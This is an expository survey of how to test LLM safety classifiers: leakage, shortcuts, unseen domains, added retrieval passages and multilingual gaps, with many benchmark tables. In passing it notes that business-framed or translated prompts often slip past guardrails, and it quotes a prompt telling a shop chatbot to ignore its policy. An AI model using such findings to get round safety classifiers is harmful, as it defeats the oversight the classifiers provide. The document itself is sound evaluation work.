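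An ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcut. Feng and colleagues reduced it in seven classifiers by switching off a small share of each model's internal components. The average rate of failures caused by refusal sentences fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, but average F1 on the unedited test set barely changed, going from 75.3% to 75.0%. Two classifiers can therefore have nearly the same F1 even if one relies on the shortcut far more than the other.

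The tester should also make the reverse edit, which keeps the alarming words and changes the meaning. Otherwise a classifier that flags everything would pass. A Polish version of HateCheck, a set of texts written to test specific kinds of hateful and harmless language, contains suitable items. In the tests by Górski and colleagues, Baszta's hate category was correct on 93% of the texts that contained swearing but no hate. It often mistook criticism of hate for hate, and was correct on only 48% to 61% of the texts that quoted or mentioned hate in order to condemn it.

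### Explaining a fall from 91% to 34%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The fall is too large to be chance, since the Wilson interval for the new prompts is 27% to 42%. Young suggests that public prompts may have leaked into the classifier's training data but acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove it, and there are several other possible explanations.

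One is the mix of items. About 62% of the public prompts are violating, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a classifier that rarely flags anything will have lower accuracy on the new prompts even if its recall is unchanged. Recall can be worked out from the published totals, though only as a range, because the results for the ten permitted new prompts are not given separately. (Young's list of sources adds up to 610 permitted prompts instead of the stated 510, but the accuracy figures fit 510.)

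| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Rule that flags everything | 61.5% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |

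The mix explains essentially all of the 26-point fall for LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose recall was about the same on both sets, but almost none of the fall for Qwen3Guard-8B, which caught far fewer of the new violating prompts. Young recommends using the gap between public and new prompts as the main measure of a classifier, but a rule that flags everything would then rank first, because it improves by 32 points on the new prompts (last row).

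The new prompts may also be harder. Many of the public ones are blunt requests or use well-known jailbreaks, while most of the new ones present a request as business or research. Classifiers from several companies did poorly on the same prompts. On the 28 with a business setting, 96.8% of their verdicts were wrong, and the best classifier caught only a quarter of them. A public prompt rewritten in this style might be just as hard, whether or not the original had leaked.

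Some of the labels probably fall outside the classifiers' policies. One new prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix, as a careful parent might. It is one of ten borderline prompts. The classifiers wrongly allowed prompts in this group at a combined rate of 87.8%, which is possible only if at least nine of the ten are labelled as prompts to refuse. Another new prompt asks a shop to ignore its returns policy and explain how to get a refund. A shop's chatbot should perhaps refuse, but there is no obvious reason for a harmful-content classifier to flag it. The annotators agreed closely (κ = 0.89), but this shows only that they applied the same rule, which may not be the rule the classifiers learned.

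Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label complicates this, because borderline prompts are the most likely to receive it. When Górski and colleagues counted that label as a flag instead of as safe, a smaller Qwen3Guard model's F1 on Polish social media posts rose from 0.26 to 0.62, and its false alarm rate rose from 8% to 47%. If Young's scoring counted "controversial" as safe, that choice may explain some of the 86 to 96 misses on the new prompts.

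The public prompts also contain a possible shortcut. Of the 800 violating prompts, 700 come from two jailbreak collections that supplied no permitted prompts, while the permitted prompts are mostly ordinary conversations. A classifier that had learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak would do well on the public prompts, even if it had never seen any of them before, but badly on politely worded business questions.

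Leakage is still possible. Public jailbreak collections are an obvious source of training data for a safety classifier, and Feng and colleagues list Qwen3Guard among the classifiers whose training data is undisclosed. But harder prompts, unsuitable labels and the shortcut would also lower recall, so the size of the fall does not show how much of it leakage caused.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

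Each explanation predicts a different result if the tester changes one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of items | Score violating and permitted prompts separately | Recall is similar on public and new prompts |
| Labels outside the policy | Have people relabel the new prompts under the classifier's own policy | Many misses become correct verdicts |
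| Harder prompts | Rewrite the new prompts as blunt requests, and the public ones in a business setting | Recall depends on the style, whichever set the prompt came from |
| Shortcut | Add harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks | The classifier flags many of them |
| Leakage | Write unpublished twins of the public prompts | Recall falls on the twins, but only for classifiers that saw the originals |

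The tester should first relabel the prompts and remove any that the classifier's policy doesn't forbid, since a supposed miss on such a prompt isn't evidence of leakage or difficulty. For the leakage test, each twin should contain the same kind of request as its original and match its length, tone and degree of disguise, but use new wording and details.

The twins may still be slightly harder by accident, so the test also needs a classifier that has not seen the originals. Suppose the invented classifier catches 285 of the 300 original violating items and 255 of their twins, a fall of 10 points. The developer trains the same model again without the originals or any near copies, and this version catches 264 originals and 252 twins, a fall of 4 points. Those 4 points can't come from leakage, so they suggest that the twins are a little harder. The remaining 6 points are an estimate of what leakage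 added to the original score. The tester can calculate an interval for this estimate by resampling whole pairs, keeping each original with its twin and with both classifiers' verdicts.

Only the developer can retrain the classifier in this way. An outsider could use a different classifier released before the public prompts, but features specific to that classifier might make the twins harder or easier for it. Using several older classifiers would show how much the fall varies among models that can't have been trained on the originals.

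## Testing domains that the corpus leaves out

A corpus can pass every check for leakage and shortcuts and still contain nothing like the texts a particular deployer receives. Most corpora get their breadth from a list of harms. The invented corpus covers 12 categories of harm, but it may not contain anything like a message from a bank's customer, a nurse or a programmer. An unseen domain is a field of use, such as banking or nursing, that is absent from the training data or the test corpus.

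Suppose that one of the 12 categories is "illegal advice". Three deployers could each have a rule with that name:

| Invented deployer | Violating | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | "How do I split up a deposit so that nobody reports it?" | "Which transfers count as money laundering?" |
| Clinic | "How do I get a second prescription without my doctor knowing?" | "How much morphine would be too much for this patient?" |
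| Coding assistant | "Write a program that secretly copies my girlfriend's messages" | "How do I kill all the child processes?" |

The violating questions all ask for help with something illegal, but the permitted ones have in common only that they are routine in one workplace and might look alarming elsewhere. A general corpus whose permitted items are mostly everyday chat has few questions like these, so a classifier's false alarm rate on that corpus may be an even poorer guide to a new domain than its recall.

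### Holding out a whole source

Developers usually split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Each source then makes up about the same share of both parts, so the test measures performance on new items from familiar sources. To simulate an unseen domain, a developer has to remove every item from one domain or source, train on the rest, and test on the removed items.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares the two methods for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One classifier, a simple statistical model that used the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUROC of 0.997 on test items from the datasets it had trained on, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out completely. This means it ranked 0.3% of violating-permitted pairs in the wrong order in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Some of the increase may come from pooling the results, because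 scores from classifiers trained on different data may not be on the same scale.

Grouping related items is a weaker precaution than testing on domains the corpus leaves out. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware put each base prompt, its harmless counterpart and all their variants and translations on the same side of the split. This keeps near copies of training prompts out of the test set, but both sides still come from the same constitution and generation process.

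Lin and colleagues ran a test of this kind with ToxicChat as the unseen domain. They trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat's prompts. Training on ToxicChat's own training half gave an F1 of 72.1%. Training on one of six older datasets gave between 0% and 51.6%. The highest of these scores came from ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse aimed at conversational AI. Training on all six together gave only 42.7%, so similarity to the intended use apparently mattered more than variety. The older datasets may also define toxicity differently, so unfamiliar inputs may not explain the whole loss.

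### Finance, medicine and law

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a classifier and a test set for three professional fields. They collected 2,646 technical terms, mainly from Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. One was a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so this is a request for help with misrepresentation, although none of its words looks dangerous.

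The test set has 2,275 items. The table gives F1 for prompts, with the average over six public corpora for comparison.

| Classifier | Finance | Medicine | Law | Public corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.4% | 38.5% | 11.8% | 68.4% |

The team also retrained ExpGuard without the 19,907 training items from the three fields. Its F1 on prompts in the specialised test set fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, while its average on the public corpora fell from 85.7% to 85.1%. A deployer who had only the public scores would have seen little difference between the two versions.

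Specialised training data explains less of ExpGuard's success on responses than on prompts. ExpGuard led WildGuard by 15 points on responses (92.7% against 77.4%), but it still scored 92.0% when trained without the specialised data. The eight-point effect on prompts may overstate what the classifier learned about the three fields. The same process produced the training and test items, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with how GPT-4o writes such prompts.

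The labels also had limited expert review. Three language models supplied them, and team members with banking experience then checked the financial ones. Agreement was high (κ = 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses), but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the labels in those fields. Some labels also depend on which policy is applied. One "harmful" prompt asks how to carry out arbitrage betting, which exploits differences between bookmakers' odds. *ExpGuard* acknowledges that this isn't always illegal, and the policy for a newspaper's betting column would probably permit the question.

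It is uncertain whether one model can handle every domain well. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on GuardZoo, a set of 32,460 human-labelled items in 15 categories of harm. They argue that different threats need different decision boundaries, which interfere with each other when a single model has to learn them all. The ExpGuard results don't fit this well, since adding three fields raised the specialised score without lowering the public average. But ExpGuard only has to separate safe from unsafe, and interference may be worse for a model that must also identify the type of threat.

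### Eight domains built from written policies

Another way to cover more domains is to start with their rules, as Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *GuardSet-X*. (They first released it as PolyGuard, but it is unrelated to the multilingual classifiers of that name.) A software agent collected more than 150 policies, including social networks' guidelines, codes from bar associations and the EU AI Act. GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules from them and sorted these into more than 400 risk categories. Language models with weak safeguards then wrote items that broke a particular rule, and further prompting turned these into permitted versions on the same topic. The dataset has more than 100,000 items, including single questions, statements and whole conversations.

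The team ran 19 classifiers on these items. The table gives F1 scores for four of the classifiers in all eight domains. Where the team subdivided a domain, the table uses only one part of it.

| Domain | Granite Guardian 3B | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 71.1% | 76.0% | 62.1% | 38.7% |
| Human resources (service companies) | 80.1% | 77.0% | 36.3% | 30.5% |
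| Finance | 90.4% | 86.5% | 58.5% | 1.9% |
| Law | 80.2% | 76.4% | 56.6% | 2.8% |
| Education | 80.0% | 69.4% | 33.5% | 18.2% |
| Code generation | 63.8% | 55.0% | 39.0% | 25.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 85.0% | 80.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% |
| General regulation (EU AI Act) | 67.9% | 56.6% | 5.3% | 11.7% |

Because about half the items are violating, a rule that flags everything would have an F1 of about 67%. Llama Guard 4 beats that score only in cybersecurity. None of the 19 classifiers beats it in code generation, where the best score is 64.0%.

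Recall alone would be misleading here. Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall in law, 86.6%, but its F1 is only 62.2%, so it must have flagged most of the permitted items too. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 has an F1 between 46% and 52% throughout and a recall between 44% and 53%, while tossing a coin would give about 50% for both. Kang and colleagues nevertheless take its higher average F1 than the 8B version's (0.485 against 0.423) as evidence that smaller classifiers can be better.

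Two test sets for the same field can give the same classifier different scores. On financial prompts, ShieldGemma and WildGuard each score about the same on GuardSet-X and ExpGuard's test set, but Llama Guard 3 8B gets 49.6% on one and 74.3% on the other. GuardSet-X's financial rules come from regulators and policy bodies and cover subjects such as insider trading and money laundering, while ExpGuard's prompts start from technical terms. A bank should read the prompts before relying on a score labelled "finance".

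A classifier can score low because its policy differs from the rules being tested, even if it applies that policy well. For instance, the rules for code generation cover insecure programming patterns, but a classifier designed to detect hate and violence isn't meant to flag a program with a security hole. The classifier is unsuitable for the deployer either way, though one that takes its policy as input may only need the new rules.

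An update can also improve a classifier in one domain and make it worse in another. On items based on Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, and on misinformation it rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But on hate speech it fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third version and the fourth. A deployer who moves to a new version of a classifier should repeat the tests for every domain where they use it.

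The set has gaps of its own. Most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, and medicine is not one of the eight domains. (Versions of the items with text added to fool the classifiers are a separate test, of evasion.)

### One classifier on seven corpora

The effect of changing the corpus is just as visible among the public benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives F1 on seven of them for Astroware's classifiers and several others. (They include the original Aegis set as well as Aegis 2.0, but not XSTest.)

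| Corpus | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard 8B | ShieldGemma 27B | HaloGuard 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 set | 73.5% | 68.8% | 80.5% | 87.4% |
| Aegis | 67.8% | 91.4% | 69.0% | 88.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 70.6% | 86.1% | 71.6% | 89.2% |
| ToxicChat | 51.3% | 68.9% | 72.9% | 84.5% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 98.0% | 99.5% | 84.4% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench | 97.2% | 100.0% | 57.3% | 99.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 73.0% | 88.9% | 54.3% | 96.2% |

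The same Llama Guard 4 model scores 98.0% on SimpleSafetyTests and 51.3% on ToxicChat. Which classifier does better also depends on the corpus, so a difference in overall difficulty can't fully explain the results. ShieldGemma is 12 points ahead of Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's set and 35 points behind on WildGuardTest.

Prevalence could explain all of Llama Guard 4's fall in F1 from 98.0% on SimpleSafetyTests to 51.3% on ToxicChat. SimpleSafetyTests measures only recall, so the F1 of 98.0% means a recall of about 96%. Only 7.1% of ToxicChat prompts are violating, so the same recall with a false alarm rate of about 14% would produce an F1 of 51.3%. But the F1 would be the same if the classifier missed most of the violating prompts, with a recall of 40% and a false alarm rate of 1.2%.

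The second case would still have two possible causes. ToxicChat's prompts come from real users and may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which would be a shift in the inputs. Or the labels may follow a different policy from the classifier's. Lin and colleagues labelled attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content as toxic, even where the wording seemed harmless. These attempts make up 1.75% of all prompts and about a quarter of the toxic ones, so a classifier whose policy doesn't cover them would have a recall of at most about 75%.

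F1 scores alone can't show how much each cause contributed. As in the experiment at the end of the previous section, a tester would score violating and permitted items separately and have people relabel them under the classifier's own policy. Only the errors that remained after relabelling would be evidence that unfamiliar inputs were a cause.

### Adding documents that change nothing

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): they search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such passages affect a classifier's verdict. The experiment added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks. Because the question itself stayed the same, the correct verdict should have stayed the same too.

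The study tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, instructed to act as classifiers. When checking prompts, the five models changed their verdicts on 3% to 24% of questions, with an average of 10.9%. On average, 72% of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of questions. About 90% of those changes turned a correct flag into a miss, so its recall fell by about 19 percentage points.

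For output guards, the team collected 54,179 responses from eight chatbots and ran the classifiers on each response with and without the passages. Verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases on average. The responses had no reference labels, so the researchers read 150 of the changed cases and found that the verdict had gone from right to wrong in 64% of them. Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on responses, although it had been the least stable on prompts.

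Adding a single passage was enough to cause most of the changes in verdict, and randomly chosen passages also caused them. Asking the gpt-oss models to reason for longer, or telling classifiers about the added context, helped only slightly. A deployer whose application adds documents should therefore put the test items into the application's own template and count how many verdicts change. The test should include permitted questions, because the added documents can cause a classifier to flag them wrongly.

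Long inputs raise a related problem, because many classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once. Astroware divides a long input into overlapping windows and flags the whole input if the classifier flags any window. This can catch harmful text wherever it appears, but it also gives the classifier several chances to raise a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 3% per window and independent errors, a harmless four-window input would have an 11.5% chance of being flagged.

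### What 79,331 items can and cannot fix

A tester might try to avoid these problems by combining corpora. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) combined four public sources and tested 14 classifiers on the resulting 79,331 items. Qwen3Guard 4B had the highest recall, 84.0%. With 43,393 violating items, the 95% interval is only about 0.3 percentage points on either side.

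Other choices moved the figure much further. Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as safe would lower its recall to 46.8%. RealToxicityPrompts supplied 85% of the items, including all the permitted ones, and its labels come from Perspective API's toxicity scores. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if its highest relevant score was above 0.5. Qwen3Guard's recall would be 71.2% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 92.3% with a cut-off of 0.7. For most of the benchmark, then, an "error" is a disagreement with Perspective API, which had a recall of only 2.7% on ToxicChat when Lin and colleagues tested it at its recommended threshold.

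Pooling can also hide a failure. Qwen3Guard missed 70 of the benchmark's 154 items from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, while WildGuard and the other three classifiers in the top five missed none. Those 70 misses lower Qwen3Guard's overall recall by less than 0.2 points. A deployer whose users send requests like those in StrongREJECT would learn more from the 154 items than from the other 79,177.

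Harsh and colleagues compared RealToxicityPrompts with the other three sources combined to check whether the ranking of classifiers depended on the source. They report that the rankings stayed consistent. This makes the ranking more credible for these kinds of text, but none of the four sources represents a bank, a clinic or a betting company.

### Building a test from the deployer's own uses

A deployer can start by listing what people will use the application for. For the invented betting company, the list might include explaining bets, handling payments, checking identities, answering complaints and helping people who want to stop gambling. The company's policy lets the chatbot answer "How do I work out the return on an each-way bet?" but not "Which horse should I back in the 3.30?" It also permits "I can't stop, please close my account", which a classifier might mistake for a message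 about self-harm.

Staff who do this work every day should help write the test items, because they know the jargon and which questions only sound suspicious. For each violating item, the writers can add a permitted one on the same subject. As calculated earlier, about 31 violating items for each use would give an interval of roughly ±10 points if recall is near 95%. The company should keep the items away from whoever trains the classifier.

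Staff can only write the questions they think of, so the company also needs a sample of real traffic, if the law and its agreement with users allow this. The ToxicChat team drew a random sample from two weeks of traffic to an anonymous chatbot demo, whose website told users that the operators might distribute their conversations. They removed personal information by hand. They also kept only the first message of each conversation, so their sample can't show how a classifier handles a request that develops over several messages.

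The share of traffic that an existing classifier flags is a poor substitute for labels. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in its collection of chatbot conversations, compared with 6.05% and 3.08% in two earlier collections. These figures don't establish the prevalence of violating messages, because a classifier with a false alarm rate of 3% would flag about 3% of messages even if none were violating. The flagged share can also understate prevalence. In ToxicChat, people judged 7.1% of prompts toxic, but the recall and precision of OpenAI's 2023 tool imply that it flagged only about 1%.

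Before relying on the classifier, the company can run it on live traffic without acting on its verdicts. Users see no change, so nobody rewords a message because the classifier blocked it. Any existing safeguards stay in place, since the new classifier isn't protecting anyone yet. Reviewers label the flagged messages together with a random sample of those the classifier passed, without knowing which were flagged.

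Suppose the betting company switches off the classifier's gambling category and tests it in this way on 10,000 messages. The classifier flags 350, and the reviewers judge 150 of those to be violating. The reviewers also label 1,000 of the 9,650 messages it passed and find 20 violating ones. That rate implies about 193 misses among all the passed messages, so the estimated recall is 150 out of 343, or 44%. Given the sample size, the true recall could be anywhere from about 34% to 55%, far below the 95% on the invented corpus. The false alarm rate is about 2%, slightly better than on the corpus.

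The reviewers then read the 20 missed messages and find that in 17 of them the user asks which horse to bet on. The corpus contained no such requests, and because the gambling category is off, the classifier has no rule against them. Excluding these requests, estimated recall is about 84%, though this estimate is based on a sample with only three missed messages. The company therefore needs a rule or a separate classifier for betting tips, and a larger sample to find out whether the remaining fall from 95% is real.

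## Testing each language separately

A classifier that works in English may let harmful text through in another language because it learned to recognise such text only in English. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, ran several classifiers on collections of toxic text. One of them, DuoGuard, caught about 93% of the texts in two English collections, but only 9% of the toxic Thai tweets and 0.7% of the Ukrainian texts. The collections differ in more than language, but probably not by enough to explain such a large drop.

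A classifier may also treat a language or script as a sign of harm. In an early design of HaloGuard, Astroware translated only the harmful training examples. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the classifier then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. Astroware now translates harmless examples as well.

An average over languages can hide both failures. Suppose a deployer translates the invented corpus into nine languages and the invented classifier does as well as in English on all but two of them:

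| Invented example | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and seven other languages, each | 95% | 3% | 0.96 |
| Language A | 60% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Language B | 97% | 45% | 0.80 |
| Average of all ten | 92% | 7% | 0.92 |

The classifier misses 40% of the violating messages in language A and blocks nearly half of the harmless ones in language B, even though its averages look respectable.

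### What an average F1 of 86.1% concealed

PolyGuardPrompts, the test set that Kumar and colleagues built, has about 29,000 prompts with responses, in 17 languages. Astroware used the prompts to test HaloGuard. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 86.1%, almost the same as a PolyGuard classifier ten times its size (86.0%). The results by language group were much less even:

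| Language group | False alarm rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 87.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 86.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 85.9% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 89.8% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 66.2% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 66.6% |
| Average | 23.9% | 1.9% | 86.1% |

In the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, HaloGuard caught more than 90% of the violating prompts but also flagged about two thirds of the permitted ones. The figures imply that about 43% of the prompts are violating, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 60%, not far below HaloGuard's 66%.

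The group names are broader than the data behind them. Hindi is the only Indic language in PolyGuardPrompts, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls these results internal in one sentence, but the averages in the table can be reproduced by counting each of the 17 PolyGuardPrompts languages once. The two worst rows therefore probably cover only Hindi and Thai, and not languages such as Bengali, Tamil or Vietnamese. Ten of the other languages are European, so the two very poor results lower the average F1 by less than three points.

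Astroware gives two false alarm rates for English. Its discussion compares the other language groups with 4.3%, the classifier's average over seven English benchmarks, while its table gives 22.1%, which appears to be the rate on the English part of PolyGuardPrompts. The second figure is the fairer comparison because the prompts differ only in language. Every group looks much worse than English when compared with 4.3%, but when compared with 22.1%, the European languages do better, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic are about level, and only Hindi and Thai are clearly worse. Astroware also describes the miss rate as lower than in English for every group, because it compares them with the 9.5% from the seven benchmarks. In the table, the English miss rate is 0.3%, and every other group's is higher.

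Even the 22.1% is hard to reconcile with Astroware's other results. PolyGuardPrompts is a translation of WildGuardTest, so its English part should be the same 1,725 prompts. Yet HaloGuard's F1 is 95.9% on WildGuardTest and 87.1% on that English part. Astroware may have used different thresholds, or the labels may differ, since Kumar and colleagues used language models to help settle the PolyGuardPrompts labels.

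The cause of the Hindi and Thai failures is unclear. Astroware suggests that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest share of harmful examples in training, but by its own figures those shares were 28.7% and 30.1%, higher than the 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. An unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese and Arabic don't use the Latin alphabet and have false alarm rates close to English. A version of HaloGuard five times as large still flagged 60.7% of the permitted Indic prompts and 52.6% of the Southeast Asian ones.

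### How translation changes a test item

Translated items have an advantage for testing because each has an English original. If the classifier gives the two versions different verdicts, the tester can compare the texts to see whether only the language differs. But this works only if the translation keeps the meaning, and translators often lose some of it.

Astroware found that language models tend to turn slang and terse requests into polished, formal prose. They may also soften a harmful request or refuse to translate it. In one case, a model refused in Swahili, and an English keyword filter failed to catch the refusal, so it entered the data as a translation. Errors like these distort a test score. If a translator makes a violating prompt harmless but the prompt keeps its "violating" label, a classifier that correctly permits the text is marked as having missed a violation.

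Automatic checks can fail in the same languages as the translators. Astroware used a language model to check whether translations of harmful prompts had kept their intent. In an Amharic pilot, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and a separate check for refusals had found accurate. Astroware switched the checker off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. For those languages it relies on filters that catch refusals and repetitive nonsense but miss requests that became milder in translation.

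Kumar and colleagues had people check 50 items in each language, split between the training and test data. The annotators rated the translations 81 out of 100 for quality on average, and their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions almost always matched. However, each annotator judged both versions, which probably encouraged matching answers. Annotators agreed only moderately with each other on what was harmful (0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa). The translations may therefore have preserved the labels' meaning well but also copied every doubtful English label into 16 more languages.

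Even a perfect translation keeps the original choice of harms. *All Languages Matter* (2023) started from a Chinese collection to create XSafety, an early multilingual benchmark, and removed the sentences tied to Chinese culture so that the rest would make sense everywhere. Professional translators then proofread the translations twice. The paper acknowledges that the translated sentences may not represent harm in the other cultures. Removing local references makes a set easier to translate, but it also removes the slurs, rumours and institutions that a classifier used in one country needs to recognise.

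Two translated benchmarks can also have the same source. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes SEALS, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, as an unchecked Google translation of WildGuardMix. PolyGuardPrompts also comes from WildGuardMix, so good results on both are weaker evidence than good results on two unrelated benchmarks. Astroware used 49,550 WildGuard records as models of phrasing for its training data. It says it took only training items from its benchmark sources, so the test items need not have leaked, but they would still resemble the training data in style. Exact text matching, which exposed the leak in the Polish classifier Baszta, can't find an English prompt that reappears in Thai.

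### Benchmarks written for one place

Newer benchmarks start from local harms. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), for example, uses 25 categories of harm for each country, based on its institutions, platforms and laws. To separate the effect of the language from that of local knowledge, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, built three sets in seven Southeast Asian languages, each with matching English versions:

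- The general set contains items from English benchmarks. People edited the machine translations and could make them ruder or more natural.
- For the second set, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about local subjects such as festivals and public figures.
- The third set concerns things people should not do in each country, and many of its items depend on local norms and taboos.

The researchers measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. Averaged over the models tested, AUPRC for prompts was about six points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English on all three sets. The subject made a much larger difference, as AUPRC was about 36 points lower on the third set than on the general set even when the prompts were in English. Models did well on the second set, so local names alone don't explain the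 drop.

Part of the 36-point gap may come from the mix of labels. AUPRC depends on prevalence, the share of items that are harmful, and a classifier that ranks items at random gets an AUPRC equal to that share. Four people labelled each item in the third set, and items without a clear majority became "sensitive". The researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe, which lowers prevalence and therefore AUPRC. For responses, they counted sensitive items as harmful, and the gap was still large at 21 points. No single figure shows how much of the gap comes from missing local knowledge.

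Some of the disagreement will remain no matter who does the labelling. In Thailand, insulting the royal family has legal consequences. Criticising it is legal, but some people find it inappropriate, and the annotators disagreed about whether such criticism was safe. A deployer has to decide this in its policy before a classifier's verdict can be right or wrong.

Telling a model to consider local norms doesn't reliably replace a stated rule. Tasawong and colleagues gave three general models such an instruction. On the third set's prompts in Southeast Asian languages, AUPRC rose by 7.3 points for a model trained on large amounts of text from the region, but fell by 2.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.5 for GPT-4o.

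In contrast, *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules from 17 regulatory sources in their original languages. It covers 13 language settings and separates French in France from French in Canada, because the same words can fall under different rules. The items were not translated, but language models wrote them, so they may not read like text from local users. Five models also labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. This removes many of the doubtful cases that a deployed classifier would face. Native speakers who judged 80 items in each language agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average.

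### Messages that mix languages

Many people switch languages within a message (code-switching) or type a language in a different script. "Kal ka weather kaisa rahega?" asks what tomorrow's weather will be like, in Hindi typed in Latin letters with one English word. Astroware told its translation models to write Hindi in its own script, Devanagari, and never in this form. It acknowledges that HaloGuard only partly covers mixed-language attacks. A good result on formal Hindi may therefore be weak evidence of how well a classifier handles Hindi that is mixed with English or typed in Latin letters.

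Kumar and colleagues found that adding real multilingual conversations to translated training data made their classifiers more robust, including on code-switched text. Real messages are also the best source for a test set, because people who invent messages may not mix languages the way users do. A tester can also have native speakers write each message in three forms: one language in its usual script, the same language in Latin letters, and a natural mixture of languages. If the meaning stays the same but the classifier's verdicts differ, at least one verdict is wrong. Half the messages should be permitted ones, since an odd spelling may trigger a false alarm.

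### Changing the language of the policy

With a policy-reading classifier, the tester also has to choose the language of the policy. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this with conversations in ten African languages. They started from questions that local professionals, such as health workers and lawyers, had written to provoke harmful answers. They used language models to turn these into English policies and conversations, then Google Translate to translate them into the African languages. The table gives F1 for three classifiers and one general model.

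| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5% | 87.6% | 76.5% |

Translating the policy lowered gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score by almost 30 points but raised DynaGuard-8B's, so a deployer should test both the original and translated policies. Some of the losses may come from bad translations, because an automatic scorer rated the translated policies much lower than the conversations in several languages. In Igbo, the average was 43% for policies and 92% for conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues removed any pair in which either part scored 70% or less, a threshold they chose with help from one native speaker in each of four languages. This left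 only 39 test items in Nyanja and 74 in Luganda, too few for a useful result in either language.

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test published by Mozilla.ai, used a much smaller set but checked it by hand. The set had 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, each in both English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered all 60, giving 180 responses. Three guardrails then judged every response under an English policy and a Farsi version with the same meaning.

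When only the policy's language changed, the guardrail Glider, which scores from 0 to 4, changed its score by at least two points on 22 to 32 of each chatbot's 60 responses. FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, did so on at most two of the 60. Its averages were all above 4, so its consistency may come from scoring nearly everything highly rather than from following the policy in both languages. It also scored responses higher than the human rater did, especially the Farsi responses from two of the three chatbots. The third guardrail, which used GPT-5-nano to give yes-or-no verdicts, changed its verdict on 10% to 21% of the responses.

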